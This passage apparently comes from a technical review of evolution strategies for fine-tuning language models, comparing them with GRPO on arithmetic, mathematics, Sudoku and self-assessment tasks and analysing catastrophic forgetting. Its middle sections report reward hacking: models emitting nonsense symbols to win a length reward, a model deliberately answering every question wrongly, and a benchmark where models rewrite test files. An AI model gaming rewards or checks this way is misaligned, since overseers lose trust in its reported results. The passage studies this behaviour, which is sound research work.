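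The gap between 30 and 10,000 is smaller if one counts answers instead of perturbations. Salimans and colleagues scored each perturbation on one episode of a game or simulation. The arithmetic experiment had 200 training problems, so 30 models attempting all of them produce 6,000 answers per update. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* explains that scoring each perturbation on hundreds of answers uses graphics processors efficiently, and proposes perturbations that take less computation, so that each answer can use a different one. More answers per perturbation make each score more reliable, but they don't add directions to the search.

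The number 30 may also partly reflect z-scores. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights with only two perturbations and a right-or-wrong reward. With z-scores, training collapsed or made the models worse, but without them it improved accuracy on school mathematics problems and question classification. Normalisation is a problem here because two unequal rewards always have z-scores of 1 and −1, so solving one more problem by luck moves the weights as far as solving fifty more. Cho and Han do not conclude that two perturbations are always enough. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* adds that a larger language model needs a smaller population.

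### The Countdown experiment

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Training mainly rewards a correct final equation, with a small bonus for the right format and no reward for individual reasoning steps.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen and Llama families. They trained on 200 problems for 500 updates and tested on 2,000 others, with a population of 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005 for every model. If each perturbed model attempted every training problem at each update, a run generated 3 million answers.

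The main method they compare against is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning method for language models. It samples several answers to each problem, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and uses backpropagation to make the better answers more probable. They also tested PPO, an older method that usually trains a second network to estimate future reward, and Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO. The table below divides the reinforcement learning runs into two groups. The first uses small public codebases for PPO and GRPO, and the second uses VERL, a more mature library, for GRPO and Dr.GRPO. The figures are percentages of test problems solved, and the table shows the best result from each group.

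| Model | Before | Small codebases | VERL | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

ES had the highest accuracy on all seven models. Its lead over the best reinforcement learning run ranged from 0.9 points on Qwen-2.5-0.5B to 16.7 on Qwen-2.5-3B. With 2,000 test problems, the difference between two accuracies near 15% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The leads on Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B could therefore be due to the choice of test problems, but the leads of 6 points or more are too large for that.

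### How fair the comparison is

The reinforcement learning results depend heavily on the software. On Qwen-2.5-3B, the best run from the small codebases solved 32.5% of problems, 28 points behind ES, while VERL's Dr.GRPO solved 43.8%, 17 points behind. On Qwen-2.5-0.5B, changing the software raised the best reinforcement learning result from 0.5% to 13.5%, nearly as high as ES. Qiu and colleagues write that reinforcement learning failed on some models while ES worked on all of them, but reinforcement learning with VERL substantially improved all seven. Their figures still support the claim that ES was better on this task.

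They also did less to tune the stronger baselines. For the small codebases, they tried four combinations of learning rate and KL penalty for each model and kept the best. The KL penalty discourages a model from giving answers that were improbable before fine-tuning. For VERL, they used the default settings for mathematics. A similar search might have improved the VERL results too, so the comparison is less conservative towards ES than they suggest.

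Part of the remaining gap could come from the penalty itself, which the ES runs did not have. Dr.GRPO, which ran without the penalty, did better than VERL's ordinary GRPO on six of the seven models, including by 6 points on Qwen-2.5-3B. Dr.GRPO also differs in how it scales rewards and combines the losses of different tokens, so these results can't isolate the penalty's effect.

ES used the same settings for every model, which is good evidence that it doesn't need retuning for each one. Reinforcement learning made little progress on some models unless the learning rate and penalty were right, and finding the right values adds to the resources it needs.

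All methods had the same budget of answers, and ES was ahead throughout training, so its higher accuracy did not come from seeing more answers. But the same number of answers can take different amounts of computing time. ES skips backpropagation, which Salimans and colleagues estimate saves about two thirds of the computation per episode, though the saving may be smaller for language models because generating long answers is slow. ES also spends time changing the model's weights before testing each perturbation. A comparison of running times on the same hardware would be more useful to someone choosing between the methods.

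Qiu and colleagues attribute the advantage of ES to the lower variance of weight noise when answers are long, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for this explanation. The Countdown comparison can't provide it, because the methods also differed in decoding, penalties and reward normalisation.

### Mathematics, ARC-AGI and Sudoku

The final version of the paper adds harder tasks. For mathematics, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They tested it on five benchmarks, including the olympiad-style OlympiadBench and problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The model fine-tuned with ES outperformed the original on all five, and they describe its results as competitive with three published models trained by PPO, GRPO and Dr.GRPO.

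This comparison is weaker than the one on Countdown. Qiu and colleagues did not train the rival models themselves, and one of those models had learned from a different set of problems. They also had no separate validation set, so they chose which of their own checkpoints (saved versions of the model) to report by their benchmark scores, which favours checkpoints that were lucky on those particular problems. One checkpoint, for example, was the best on MATH500, one of the five tests. But the rivals benefited from much more tuning for mathematics, while ES used almost the same settings as on Countdown.

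ARC-AGI is a benchmark of visual puzzles. The model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Qiu and colleagues wrote the colours as digits and had the model write the rule as a short program. After 1,500 updates with 50 perturbations each, Qwen-2.5-14B's solve rate rose from 0.2% to 29.5%. They trained on 200 puzzles and tested on 200 others. They did not run reinforcement learning on this task, but cite a report in which GRPO brought minimal gains.

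The Sudoku experiment uses 4×4 grids. In the main results, Qwen-2.5-3B improved from solving 2.5% of puzzles to 69.5%, while the appendix gives 2% and 66.5%. Training used 800 puzzles and 2,500 updates with 32 perturbations each, for a total of 64 million answers.

The Sudoku test is also easier than it looks. There are only 288 ways to fill in a four-by-four grid correctly. If the puzzle generator drew from these evenly, about 94% of the test puzzles shared a solution with a training puzzle. The model could then do well partly by remembering completed grids and finding one that fits the clues. In Qiu and colleagues' sample answer, the fine-tuned model outputs each correct row with hardly any deduction, which is consistent with this. The result shows that ES can teach a model the task, but it is weak evidence that ES improves logical reasoning in general.

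### Rewards for whole answers

The same procedure could use as its reward a judge's verdict on whether a reply gives dangerous instructions, or a test of whether an agent stayed within its permissions. GRPO and PPO also learned from whole-answer scores on Countdown, so this kind of reward is not by itself a reason to prefer ES.

None of Qiu and colleagues' tasks tests safety, and they are easier to score than safety is. A program can check an equation or a Sudoku grid with certainty, but a judge of harmful replies can be wrong, and a search may find weights that exploit the judge's mistakes. Qiu and colleagues expect models fine-tuned by ES to be less likely to lose their ethical guardrails, and suggest that ES may make it easier to train for ethical behaviour. They base this on earlier work and on an experiment that rewarded brevity, not on any measurement of ethical behaviour.

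Scoring only the final answer also leaves the reasoning unchecked. In a Countdown example from Qiu and colleagues, the model has to make 17 from 49, 41 and 73. It first tries 49 + 41 − 73, which is correct, but miscalculates the result as 7 and moves on. It then finds 49 − (73 − 41) and receives the full reward. The error is harmless here, but to correct a model that reaches acceptable answers by unacceptable means, the reward would also have to depend on those means.

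Rare failures are a further difficulty. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000. A random set of 200 prompts would contain no such prompt about 82% of the time, and the perturbed models' scores would then differ only for reasons unrelated to the failure. Converting the scores to z-scores would rescale those differences to the usual size, so the update would still change the weights. An engineer would first have to collect prompts that cause the failure, as the repair methods for controllers and image classifiers do.

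Those prompts would need to be balanced by others that the model already handles well. Neither the Countdown reward nor the Sudoku reward penalises damage to anything outside the task. ES also updates the weights after every round of perturbations, whatever the effect, whereas ISAR rejects a candidate when a protected case fails. It would be simple to test each updated model on protected prompts and reverse the update if one failed, since the update can be reconstructed from the seeds and z-scores. But many updates might fail such a test, because each one changes billions of weights at once.

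## Training language models for brevity and for accurate self-assessment

Qiu and colleagues also used ES to train a language model to answer more briefly. The reward depended only on length, so short but useless answers could score well. Raising a score in a way its designers did not intend is called reward hacking, and it is a particular danger when the real aim, such as honesty, is hard to measure. Training with GRPO sometimes led to reward hacking in the brevity experiment, but training with ES did not. In a later experiment on self-assessment, however, ES training also led to reward hacking.

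### Rewarding short answers

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on just two prompts. One asks for 3 + 5, and the other asks whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. Each prompt comes with a short reference answer s, "8" for the sum and "No" for the penguins. If y is the model's answer, the reward is

R = −|len(y) − len(s)|

where len counts characters. In the published results, the best possible score is about 1. The content of the reference answer plays no part. For the sum, "8" and "#" earn the same full reward. For the penguins, "Yes" follows from the premises but scores lower than "No" because it is one character longer.

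Each ES update used 30 perturbed models, and each GRPO update used 30 sampled answers per prompt. Training ran for 1,000 updates, with four runs per setting. Qiu and colleagues tried GRPO with eleven KL penalty strengths β, including zero, and ES with three noise sizes σ and no KL penalty. They tested the trained models on eight other simple questions, such as the capital of France and the number of days in a week.

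They also measured how far each model had drifted from the original, using the KL divergence

KL = E[log(p_tuned(y) / p_original(y))]

averaged over the tuned model's answers. If the tuned model gives an answer with probability 0.9 and the original gave it with probability 0.3, that answer contributes log 3, or about 1.1. Two identical models have a divergence of 0. The measurement covers only the eight test questions, so it can't detect changes in the model's behaviour elsewhere.

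The table shows the settings with an average reward above 0.85, with standard deviations.

| Method | Reward | Drift (KL) | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | in some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | in some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | none |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | none |
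| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | none |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | none |

ES reached about the same rewards as GRPO with much less drift, although nothing in its reward discouraged drift. At a reward near 0.88, its divergence was a fifth of GRPO's. Its rewards also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation about five times smaller for the closest pair of ES and GRPO settings. Qiu and colleagues report a factor of 15.5, which compares the most variable GRPO setting with the less variable ES setting.

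The evidence on hacking is weaker. Qiu and colleagues write that GRPO "sometimes" produced nonsensical symbols instead of words when β was 0 or 0.01, but give no rate. They left the hacked models out of the averages, so at least one of the four runs in each of those settings must have hacked and at least one must not have. That means between two and six of the eight GRPO runs hacked, compared with none of the eight ES runs in the table. If both methods were equally prone to hacking, a split this uneven would arise by chance 23% of the time with two hacked runs and less than 0.5% of the time with six.

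GRPO also avoided hacking when β was 0.0167, reaching a reward of 0.911, but ES did not require finding that value. GRPO's results depended on the learning rate too. At 0.000002 or 0.000003, its rewards stayed close to the original model's, and it needed 0.000005 to reach the scores in the table.

### Why ES might resist reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues' main explanation is that ES optimises a distribution of models, while reinforcement learning optimises a single one. ES maximises the smoothed objective, so it favours weights whose perturbed neighbours also score well. They argue that an exploit usually has no such neighbours, so the average score around it is low and ES moves away from it.

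ES does maximise an average over random weights, but this distinguishes it from reinforcement learning less than it seems to. Reinforcement learning also maximises an average, over random answers. As σ shrinks, ES estimates the gradient of the expected reward, which GRPO's updates also approximate. The explanation therefore works only if σ is large enough for the averaging to smooth out exploits while leaving good solutions intact.

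It also requires exploits to be more fragile than honest solutions, which Qiu and colleagues did not measure. They cite Lehman and colleagues, whose ES-trained walking controllers withstood random weight changes unusually well, but that result gives no reason to think that the solutions ES finds are free of exploits. Whether a behaviour counts as an exploit depends on what the designers wanted, and neither the weights nor the reward contains that information. A model that prints one symbol after every question might even withstand noise better than one that has to retrieve eight different facts.

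ES can also move towards an exploit that only one perturbed model has found. Suppose one of 30 copies scores higher than the other 29, which all score the same. The z-score of the successful copy is √29, or about 5.4, however large its lead. With the learning rate used here, half of σ, the update moves the weights 9% of the way towards that copy. If other copies near the new weights also use the exploit, the next updates continue in the same direction.

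Qiu and colleagues offer a further explanation based on how each method discovers exploits. GRPO samples tokens at random throughout an answer, so it has many chances to produce a nonsense symbol and be rewarded for it. ES uses greedy decoding, so a perturbed model produces such a symbol only if the noise has made it the most probable token. This explanation fits the brevity experiment fairly well, but it implies that ES only finds some exploits less often and has no protection against an exploit once it finds one.

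Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute the problem mainly to the reward. A simple score inevitably gives some good and bad behaviours the same value, as the brevity reward does with "8" and "#", and strong optimisation then pushes a model towards whichever is easier to produce. On this account, changing the search method can affect how quickly a model reaches a flaw in the score, or which flaw it reaches, but does not remove the flaws.

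### A test with a known exploit

A better experiment would use a task with a deliberate loophole, so that researchers could count how often models trained with each method exploit it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) provides such a task, based on the arithmetic puzzle from the previous section. The model can solve the puzzle, or it can rewrite the test file so that the check always passes. The study includes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from the brevity experiment. When a training prompt disclosed the loophole, reinforcement learning produced models that used it almost every time, but they almost never used it when tested without that prompt.

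*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models on identical tool-use tasks and finds that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, hacks substantially more than DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could compare ES and GRPO in the same way by training two copies of one model, one with each method, on the same number of answers. They would need many runs, and should compare hacking rates at equal reward, since a model that has learned less has also had less opportunity to hack. If the original model almost never touches the test file, they should first teach it to do so occasionally. Otherwise, a lack of hacking after ES might only mean that the model never came across the loophole.

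An experiment that needs less compute could test the claim about fragility directly. Researchers would add random noise of the size ES uses to the weights of a hacking model and an honest one, then compare how quickly the average reward falls. If Qiu and colleagues are right, the hacking model's reward should fall faster. The advantage of ES should also shrink as σ does. Nobody appears to have published any of these tests by December 2026, but Qiu and colleagues listed a lower tendency to hack rewards among the advantages of ES on their ICML poster that year.

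### Asking a model whether it knows the answer

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used ES to train models to judge their own knowledge. They call the method Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment (ESMA). Three of the four authors had also worked on the brevity experiment.

ESMA prompts the model about each fact twice, in separate conversations. One prompt is a trivia question, such as which city the actor David Soul comes from. The other is a question about whether the model knows the answer, with instructions to reply only "Yes" or "No". Because the conversations are separate, the model can't base its self-assessment on an answer it has just written. The score has to combine both outputs, since a "Yes" is accurate only if the model answers the trivia question correctly.

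The reward gives one point for a correct answer and one for an accurate self-assessment.

| | Says "Yes, I know" | Says "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

If the model has a probability p of answering correctly, "Yes" earns 2p on average and "No" earns 1, so the model should claim knowledge whenever p exceeds 50%. A medical assistant might need a stricter standard. Engineers could raise the threshold to 90% by changing the reward for a confident wrong answer from 0 to −8.

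Each perturbed model's fitness is its average reward over 256 questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The search proceeds as in the earlier ES work, with 32 perturbed models per update and 750 updates, for a total of about 12 million answers.

Park and colleagues also tried rewarding only the accuracy of the self-assessment. A model can get a perfect reward by answering every question wrong and always denying that it knows the answer. Training with ES led to essentially this behavior. The model replied "I don't know" to every trivia question, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Lowering the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.0002 prevented the complete collapse, but accuracy still fell from 42.9% to 35.7%.

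This is direct evidence against the idea that exploits are generally too fragile for ES. If small perturbations had destroyed the behaviour, the perturbed copies of the model would have scored badly and the search would have been unlikely to settle there. Park and colleagues did not train with GRPO on the same reward, so the result doesn't show which method is more prone to reward hacking.

A model that always says "No" still earns 1 point per question, whatever answer it gives, so their claim that the combined reward prevents hacking by design is too strong. The original 1.5-billion-weight model averaged 0.96 and the 3-billion one 0.98, so this exploit would have raised both scores. The search did not settle on the exploit because it found better solutions, with final averages of 1.11 and 1.21.

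### Results of the self-assessment training

The simplest measure, the share of accurate self-assessments, can be misleading. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly can get 90% of its self-assessments right by always saying "Yes". Park and colleagues therefore mainly report

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where H is the share of correctly answered questions on which the model says "Yes", and F is the same share for wrongly answered ones. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the model's "Yes" carries no information about whether it is right, and Park and colleagues treat 1 as moderate. The values of H and F below follow from the accuracies and error rates that they report.

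| Model | d′ before | d′ after | H before → after | F before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 58% → 58% | 50% → 23% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 23% → 71% | 15% → 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 48% → 81% | 24% → 47% |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 20% → 69% | 19% → 33% |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 17% → 73% | 12% → 39% |

Training made every model better at telling the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. At 14 billion weights, Qwen2.5's score rose only from 0.90 to 0.95, while the older Qwen1.5's rose from 0.21 to 0.88. For comparison, GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, commercial models from late 2025, scored between 0.68 and 0.95, though they answered far more of the questions correctly than the trained models did.

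A higher d′ does not necessarily mean fewer confident mistakes. Only the smallest model became less likely to claim knowledge on questions it got wrong. The others had been too reluctant to say "Yes", and training made them say it more often, both on questions they got right and on questions they got wrong. Qwen2.5 7B gave a wrong answer while claiming to know it on 19% of all questions, up from 12% before training, even though its accuracy improved from 50% to 61%. Whether this is safer depends on whether false confidence or needless doubt does more harm to the user.

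The problem was worse on unfamiliar questions. Park and colleagues tested the models on three other question sets without training them further, and d′ rose for every model size on all three. But on NQ Open, a harder set, the share of the 3B model's self-assessments that were accurate fell from 83% to 62%. Judging by the reported figures, its confident wrong answers rose from about 7% to 31% of all questions. The model had learned to rank questions by how likely it was to be right, but its threshold for saying "Yes" did not suit questions it usually got wrong.

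Other tests suggest that the models learned more than the wording of the two prompts. On a single new prompt that asked the question and allowed the reply "I don't know", ESMA raised the 3B model's share of appropriate choices between answering and abstaining from 60% to 78%. Park and colleagues also taught the 1.5B model invented facts before applying ESMA, which raised d′ on those facts from 0.20 to 0.65. ESMA used only ordinary trivia, so the model could not have learned from it which invented facts it knew.

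They also examined which weight changes mattered. Applying only the largest 10% of the changes to the 1.5B model raised d′ to 0.75, about three quarters of the full improvement. They suggest that a small part of the network might be responsible for self-assessment, but much of this effect has a simpler explanation. If the changes followed a bell curve, the largest 10% would account for 44% of their total squared size, so they should have a large effect even if no particular part of the network were responsible. The influential weights were also spread fairly evenly through the model, which would make them hard to find in advance by fault localisation.

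### Whether reinforcement learning could have done the same

Park and colleagues argue that self-assessment suits ES because backpropagation can't compute gradients across two separate conversations. In *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026), Cognizant AI Lab, the company lab behind both experiments, likewise describes the objective as hard to express in a conventional reward pipeline.

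Reinforcement learning doesn't need a gradient that passes from one conversation to the other. If the model samples a trivia answer y and a self-assessment m independently, the gradient of the expected reward is

∇E[R(y, m)] = E[R(y, m) · (∇log p(y) + ∇log p(m))]

Backpropagation computes each term within its own conversation, and the joint reward is a number that multiplies both terms. Park and colleagues' experiments confirm that reinforcement learning can improve self-assessment. The table gives d′ for the Qwen2.5 models. Supervised fine-tuning here means training the model to predict whether its earlier answers were correct, and calibration tuning means training its stated confidence to match its accuracy.

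| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.40 | not tested | not tested |
| Calibration tuning | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| PPO | 0.31 | 0.38 | not tested |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 0.87 | not tested |
| ESMA | 0.93 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

GRPO achieved most of ESMA's improvement at both model sizes Park and colleagues tested it on. On the 3B model, ESMA also raised accuracy from 36% to 51%, while GRPO left it almost unchanged. On the 1.5B model, ESMA took under four hours on two graphics processors and GRPO took over 16 hours. When Park and colleagues applied PPO and GRPO to the model that had learned invented facts, it forgot nearly all of them before its self-assessment improved, whereas ESMA preserved them.

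It is unclear how much of this lead comes from ES itself, because Park and colleagues tuned GRPO only lightly. They tried three strengths of the KL penalty, all with a learning rate of 0.000001 and four answers per group. In the brevity experiment, GRPO hardly changed the model at twice that learning rate and needed five times that rate to compete with ES. The tasks differ, so a higher rate might not have helped here, but it was an obvious setting to try.

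ES would have a clearer advantage with a score that is defined only for a whole set of answers, such as d′. ES could use d′ directly as each perturbed model's fitness. Reinforcement learning would have to either give hundreds of answers the same reward, with little indication of which ones improved d′, or replace d′ with a reward for individual questions. ESMA also used a reward for individual questions, so the experiment did not test this advantage.

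### Refusal, toxicity and honesty

Very little published work uses gradient-free search to train a language model's weights directly on a refusal, toxicity or honesty score. ESMA comes close by training for accurate self-assessment, but that is only part of honesty, because a model that can identify an answer as false could still give it. Two papers from May 2026 address related problems. *EvoPref* (2026) uses evolutionary search to align models with several objectives at once, and *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) applies zeroth-order optimisation to make a model's safety training more robust.

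Other researchers have searched over a model's inputs instead of its weights. A language model converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) adjusts these numbers by zeroth-order optimisation to make the model's continuation less toxic. Its authors knew of no earlier work that had applied zeroth-order optimisation directly to detoxification. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) adjusts the embeddings for models that have already had safety training. On five models with 1 to 20 billion weights, the method removed nearly every response that a safety classifier flagged, usually within two steps, without forcing the models to refuse.

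Searching the embeddings involves far fewer numbers than searching the weights, and it can't damage the model's behaviour on other prompts. But it has to start again for every prompt, which adds computation to each reply. Like the shield on the underwater vehicle, it also leaves the underlying fault in place.

Engineers could reuse ESMA's procedure with a different score to train a model's weights on refusal. They would have to avoid the same kind of exploit, because a model that refused everything would earn the full reward for refusing harmful requests. Adding an equal number of harmless requests, and rewarding answers to them, would limit that model to half of the maximum score. The reward would also have to check that those answers were useful, or the model could earn it with a meaningless reply such as "#".

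## Whether evolution strategies damage a model's other abilities

ES changes every weight in a language model, but the reward usually measures only the task in training, so it doesn't reflect any decline in the model's other abilities. In January 2026, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues reported in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* that this decline occurs under ES but not under GRPO. The developers of ES and two other groups have since disputed how general the damage is and what causes it.

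### What the trained models lost

Abdi and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on four mathematics and reasoning tasks, with 200 training examples for each. The table gives the highest accuracy each run reached, in per cent.

| | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ES | 53.0 | 77.4 | 59.1 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 56.4 | 80.4 | 63.2 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ES | 15.2 | 55.2 | 32.2 | 5.6 |
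| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 37.6 | 53.8 | 35.6 | 5.9 |

They describe ES as within 3 to 4 points of GRPO. That holds for seven of the eight model-task pairs, but on Countdown with Llama, ES was 22 points behind. Qiu and colleagues got nearly the same ES result for this Llama model, but ES came out ahead in their comparison because their reinforcement learning runs did much worse. The ranking seems to depend largely on how well GRPO is set up.

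Abdi and colleagues measured forgetting by testing the Qwen model on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, during training on Countdown. With ES, the model had made nearly all its gains on Countdown after 200 updates, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling until training stopped at 500 updates, ending about 10% below its best value. HellaSwag accuracy stayed level with GRPO.

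One proposed explanation for the forgetting is the size and spread of the weight changes. After 500 updates, the ES model was about 1,000 times as far from the original weights as the GRPO model. GRPO left about 95% of the weights within a millionth of their old values, while ES moved nearly all of them. Drift and forgetting grew together, but this doesn't show that drift caused the forgetting, since any two quantities that increase during training would be correlated. The forgetting test also covered only one model, one training task and one benchmark, and the GRPO runs had a KL penalty while the ES runs had none.

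Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, removed that penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and yes-or-no reading questions, one after another, with 100 ES updates for each. When each task was trained alone, 100 ES updates beat GRPO on three of the four and lost on chemistry by 7 points, using about 3.7 times as much computation. With 300 updates, ES beat GRPO on all four, using 11 times as much computation, but training the tasks in sequence with that many updates clearly damaged performance on the earlier ones. The table shows the effects of the 100-update version after all four tasks.

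| | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the original weights | 173.0 | 1.84 |
| Weights left almost unchanged | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.5 → 73.8 | 77.5 → 78.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.7 → 81.9 | 79.7 → 78.4 |
| Countdown, from the end of its own training | 74.5 → 64.9 | 69.2 → 70.5 |

MMLU has 14,042 questions, so a loss of 3.7 points is too large to come from the choice of questions. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so neither change in its scores means much. The Countdown figures are averages of three runs, and the final ES figure has a standard deviation of 8.8 points. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES and rose slightly under GRPO. The KL penalty therefore can't explain why GRPO forgot less.

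### Why the weights drift

Hoy and colleagues explain the long distances as a random walk. Suppose the reward does not depend on some weight at all. ES still moves it by α times the z-score-weighted average of its noise. The z-scores have nothing to do with this weight's noise, so the step is random, with mean zero and variance α²/N. Successive steps are independent and their variances add. After T updates the weight has a variance of α²T/N, and over d such weights the expected squared distance is

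E‖θ_T − θ_0‖² = α²Td/N

This formula has no parameters fitted to data. With α = 0.00075, N = 30 and 4.02 billion weights, it gives a distance of 86.8 after 100 updates and 173.7 after 400. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3 and 173.0. Almost all of the model's movement is therefore what ES would produce if the reward were random.

Z-scores rescale even chance differences in reward between the copies of the model, so the steps do not shrink as the reward levels off, and the weights keep drifting after the model has learned the task. By contrast, an idealised gradient method stops moving the weights in directions that do not affect the reward.

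Hoy and colleagues also tested models whose weights lie on the straight line between the ES and GRPO solutions. Accuracy on the trained tasks did not collapse anywhere along this line, although the two methods had changed the weights in nearly unrelated directions. This fits the random-walk account, in which most of the difference between the two models comes from weight changes that don't affect accuracy on the trained tasks.

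### When a long walk does harm

A simple model shows how such a walk can leave the trained task almost untouched. Suppose a task depends on k directions in the space of weights, and that moving a distance x along any of them lowers its score by ½cx², where c measures how sharply the score falls. Other directions have no effect. The walk gives x² an average of α²T/N in every direction, so the expected loss is

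loss = ½ · c · k · α²T/N

With the settings above, α²T/N is 0.0000019 after 100 updates. If c = 10 and k = 1,000, values invented for illustration, the loss is 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points. The walk is 87 units long, but its component in those 1,000 directions is only about 0.04 units long. The real loss would be smaller, because the reward pulls the weights back along the directions that affect it.

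An ability that the reward does not measure, with the same c but 10,000 directions, would lose 9.4 points after 100 updates and 19 after 200. Training does not correct this loss unless the ability's directions happen to coincide with those of the trained task. The harm therefore depends on how many directions an ability needs, how steeply it declines along them, and how long training runs. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* derives a formula of the same form for how far random perturbations shift a model's answers to a prompt, with the total sensitivity of those answers to the weights in place of c and k.

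In the model, the untested ability is assumed to start at its peak. If it starts below its peak, a step along one of its directions can raise the score as easily as lower it, and the score drifts up and down. That would explain why some untrained abilities improve under ES, and why the same settings can give very different losses between runs.

### Recovery, and forgetting under GRPO

The developers of ES replied in a May 2026 paper, *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues), and a public summary in June. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 200 examples of one task and tracked its accuracy on several others. When the training task was Countdown, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over the first 300 updates and returned to its original level by update 500. They conclude that ES makes performance drift, often temporarily, but does not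 cause an irreversible loss.

Their own averages are less reassuring. Over three runs, HellaSwag ended 8.2 points below its starting value on average, with a standard deviation of 9.0. If one run recovered completely, the other two ended an average of 12 points down. Losses were more consistent on PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge (2.8 points), and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (6.5 points). Cognizant's public summary, *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026), contrasts temporary drift with permanent damage. But an engineer deploys one set of weights, so it matters little to the user that another 200 updates might have restored the ability.

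Their second argument, that GRPO also causes forgetting, is stronger. When they trained models on ProofWriter, a logic task, those trained with GRPO lost considerable accuracy on other tasks, especially on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, while those trained with ES showed no pronounced loss on average. Park and colleagues had also found that GRPO erased invented facts that ES preserved. Across two training tasks and several models, though, the median change on other tasks was −2.5 points for ES and +0.3 for GRPO. Both methods can cause forgetting, but ES with 30 perturbations typically causes more.

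Schweighofer and colleagues then varied the number of perturbations. The random-walk formula predicts less drift with more perturbations, and the average performance drop on six other tasks shrank from 5.2 points with 30 perturbations to 0.6 with 128, and disappeared with 256. They kept the model, the task and the 200 examples the same throughout, so this is the best evidence that the random walk causes much of the forgetting.

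### Large movement without forgetting

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, from August 2026, found little forgetting even though ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO. Its main experiments trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on five other tasks. Accuracy on those tasks changed by 0.0, +1.4 and −0.5 points under ES, and by +0.7, +2.3 and +0.9 under GRPO.

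The study attributes the earlier losses to overfitting on small training sets. That can't be the whole explanation, since Schweighofer and colleagues removed the loss without adding any examples. The August runs also used a much smaller learning rate. The experiments can be compared using α√(T/N), the typical random movement of a single weight. The figures for the August runs assume update counts calculated from the dataset sizes, about 234 for GSM8K and 630 for DeepScaleR, a larger set of mathematics problems.

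| Experiment | Random movement per weight | Change on untrained tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Hoy and colleagues, four tasks | 0.0027 | −3.7 (MMLU), +2.2 (IFEval) |
| Abdi and colleagues | 0.0020 | about −10 (HellaSwag) |
| Schweighofer and colleagues, N = 30 | 0.0020 | −5.2 |
| August study, DeepScaleR | 0.0011 | +1.1 |
| Schweighofer and colleagues, N = 128 | 0.0010 | −0.6 |
| August study, GSM8K | 0.0007 | +0.3 |
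| Schweighofer and colleagues, N = 256 | 0.0007 | +0.3 |

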